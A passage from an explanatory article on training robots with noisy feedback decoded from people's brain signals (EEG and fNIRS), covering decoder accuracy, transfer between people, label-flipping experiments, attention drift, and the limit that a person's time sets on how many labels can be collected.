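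So little was enough partly because the feedback was used only to train a rough policy, which guided the robot's exploration for the first fifth of the later training. The robot then learned from its own successes and collisions, which could correct mistakes in the feedback. A reward model that relied entirely on the decoder would not have this correction.

In some studies, decoders transfer better between tasks than between people. Xu and colleagues trained decoders on a game of catching eggs and used them for the maze. These decoders had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for decoders trained on the maze itself. The AUC is the probability that a decoder gives a wrong move a higher error score than a right one.

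Applying a classifier trained on some people to others was much harder in the 2025 fNIRS study by Santaniello and colleagues. They recorded 25 people who either watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander or a bird in a video game. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of mistakes the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 equals accuracy when half of the actions are wrong and the classifier misses mistakes as often as it raises false alarms.

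The decoder's two-class F1 scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.72 for people whose data it had trained on and from 0.44 to 0.54 for new people, with chance at 0.50. Further training on a fifth of a new person's data raised the scores for new people only to between 0.52 and 0.57. Each new user would therefore have to watch many actions whose correctness the engineers already know before the decoder could start supplying its own noisy labels.

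The scores for familiar people may also be too high. The recorded stretches overlap, so if one stretch was in the training data and its neighbour was in the test data, the decoder was tested partly on data it had been trained on.

### What happens when researchers add noise to a decoder

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (July 2026), Santaniello, Brower and colleagues used such decoders and recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm to pick up a cube and put it down elsewhere. Every version of the robot, including the baseline, learned from the same recorded movements, and some also used the decoded brain signals.

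The two-class decoders had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72. The signals helped most when they adjusted the robot's estimate of an action's future reward, by adding a value typical of the decoded class, weighted by the decoder's confidence. They helped a little when used to choose which recorded moments the robot trained on most, and made almost no difference when added to the reward.

The researchers then flipped a share of the decoder's outputs at random. For a decoder that is right 70% of the time, flipping 20% of the labels lowers accuracy to 62% and raises the equivalence ratio from 6.25 to about 17. As expected, the best versions fell back towards the baseline as the noise increased, and versions that had shown no gain did not get worse. Santaniello and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from the brain signal.

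That conclusion probably holds for part of the improvement. But when they flipped half of the outputs, the two-class decoders did about as well as the three-class ones in two of the three sets of recordings, and the three-class decoders still beat the baseline in most conditions. Labels flipped half the time carry no information, so any remaining gain must have had another source, perhaps the adjustment itself or the decoder's confidence, if the added noise left that intact.

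The signals also helped only at the start of training, until the robot succeeded in more than 20% of its attempts.

### Surprise, boredom and workload

Randomly flipping a decoder's output does not reproduce the errors that are hardest to remove by averaging. An error-related potential is a response to something unexpected, so its strength may depend on how surprising a mistake is. In the maze, Xu and colleagues' decoders caught 77% of the program's moves to a wrong square and 72% of the times it wrongly stayed put. The five mistakes they recognised best were all wrong moves.

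Accuracy also varied about twice as much between different wrong actions as between different right ones. Some of this variation could be chance if each wrong action appeared only a few times, but the pattern suggests that the decoder's errors depend on the specific action being judged.

A difference between 77% and 72% does little harm, since both kinds of mistake still cause far more alarms than right actions do. But if a mistake is so subtle that it causes no more alarms than a right action, no number of labels will discourage it. If a robot finds a good route that the person did not expect, the person's surprise may also set off alarms, and the robot may learn to avoid that route.

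A decoder's error rates can also change during a session. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a maze experiment in which some participants became bored in the second half and their error-related potentials weakened. In another study they review, doing mental arithmetic while controlling a robot had a similar effect. If a decoder goes from catching 80% of mistakes to catching 60%, while its false alarm rate stays at 20%, each label carries less than half as much information as before.

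Worse, drift can reverse a comparison between two plans. Suppose a robot tries one plan early in the session and another late. The early plan is wrong 30% of the time, and the decoder raises alarms on 38% of its actions. The late plan is wrong 40% of the time, but the decoder now misses more mistakes and raises alarms on only 36%. The worse plan looks better, and longer sessions of the same design would make this wrong conclusion seem more certain. Alternating between the plans throughout the session would avoid the problem.

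### The limit set by the person's time

Even if every error were random, a person could supply only a limited number of labels to make up for them. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the program moved every 1.5 seconds and a session lasted less than 15 minutes, which allows at most 600 labels. At an accuracy of 70%, these are worth 96 clean ones. An fNIRS decoder that reads separate six-second stretches would give 150 labels in the same time, worth 24 clean ones at the same accuracy. Overlapping the stretches produces more labels, but neighbouring labels then come from much of the same signal and probably share many errors.

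Using fewer queries therefore matters more here than for an AI judge. At 1.5 seconds per move, collecting the 506 labels in Xu and colleagues' method takes about 13 minutes, whereas watching every step takes about 52 minutes. Wang and colleagues kept the number of labels the same but had the robot ask about every action instead of only those it was unsure of. The performance of the policy learned from feedback then fell by 55% at 60% accuracy and by 43% at 70% accuracy.

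If a person can press a key, key presses may be a better source of feedback than the EEG decoder. Someone who presses the right key 95% of the time and needs three seconds per action would supply the equivalent of 243 clean labels in 15 minutes, compared with 96 from the decoder.

The advantage disappears when the person has to hurry. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to label moves in a maze by pressing keys, and excluded attempts that labelled fewer than half of the moves. In the remaining attempts, workers with 1.5 seconds per move correctly labelled 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones. With half a second, these figures fell to 56% and 22%, though Xu and colleagues appear to have counted unanswered moves as errors. Most workers said they would need at least 1.5 seconds to label every move correctly.
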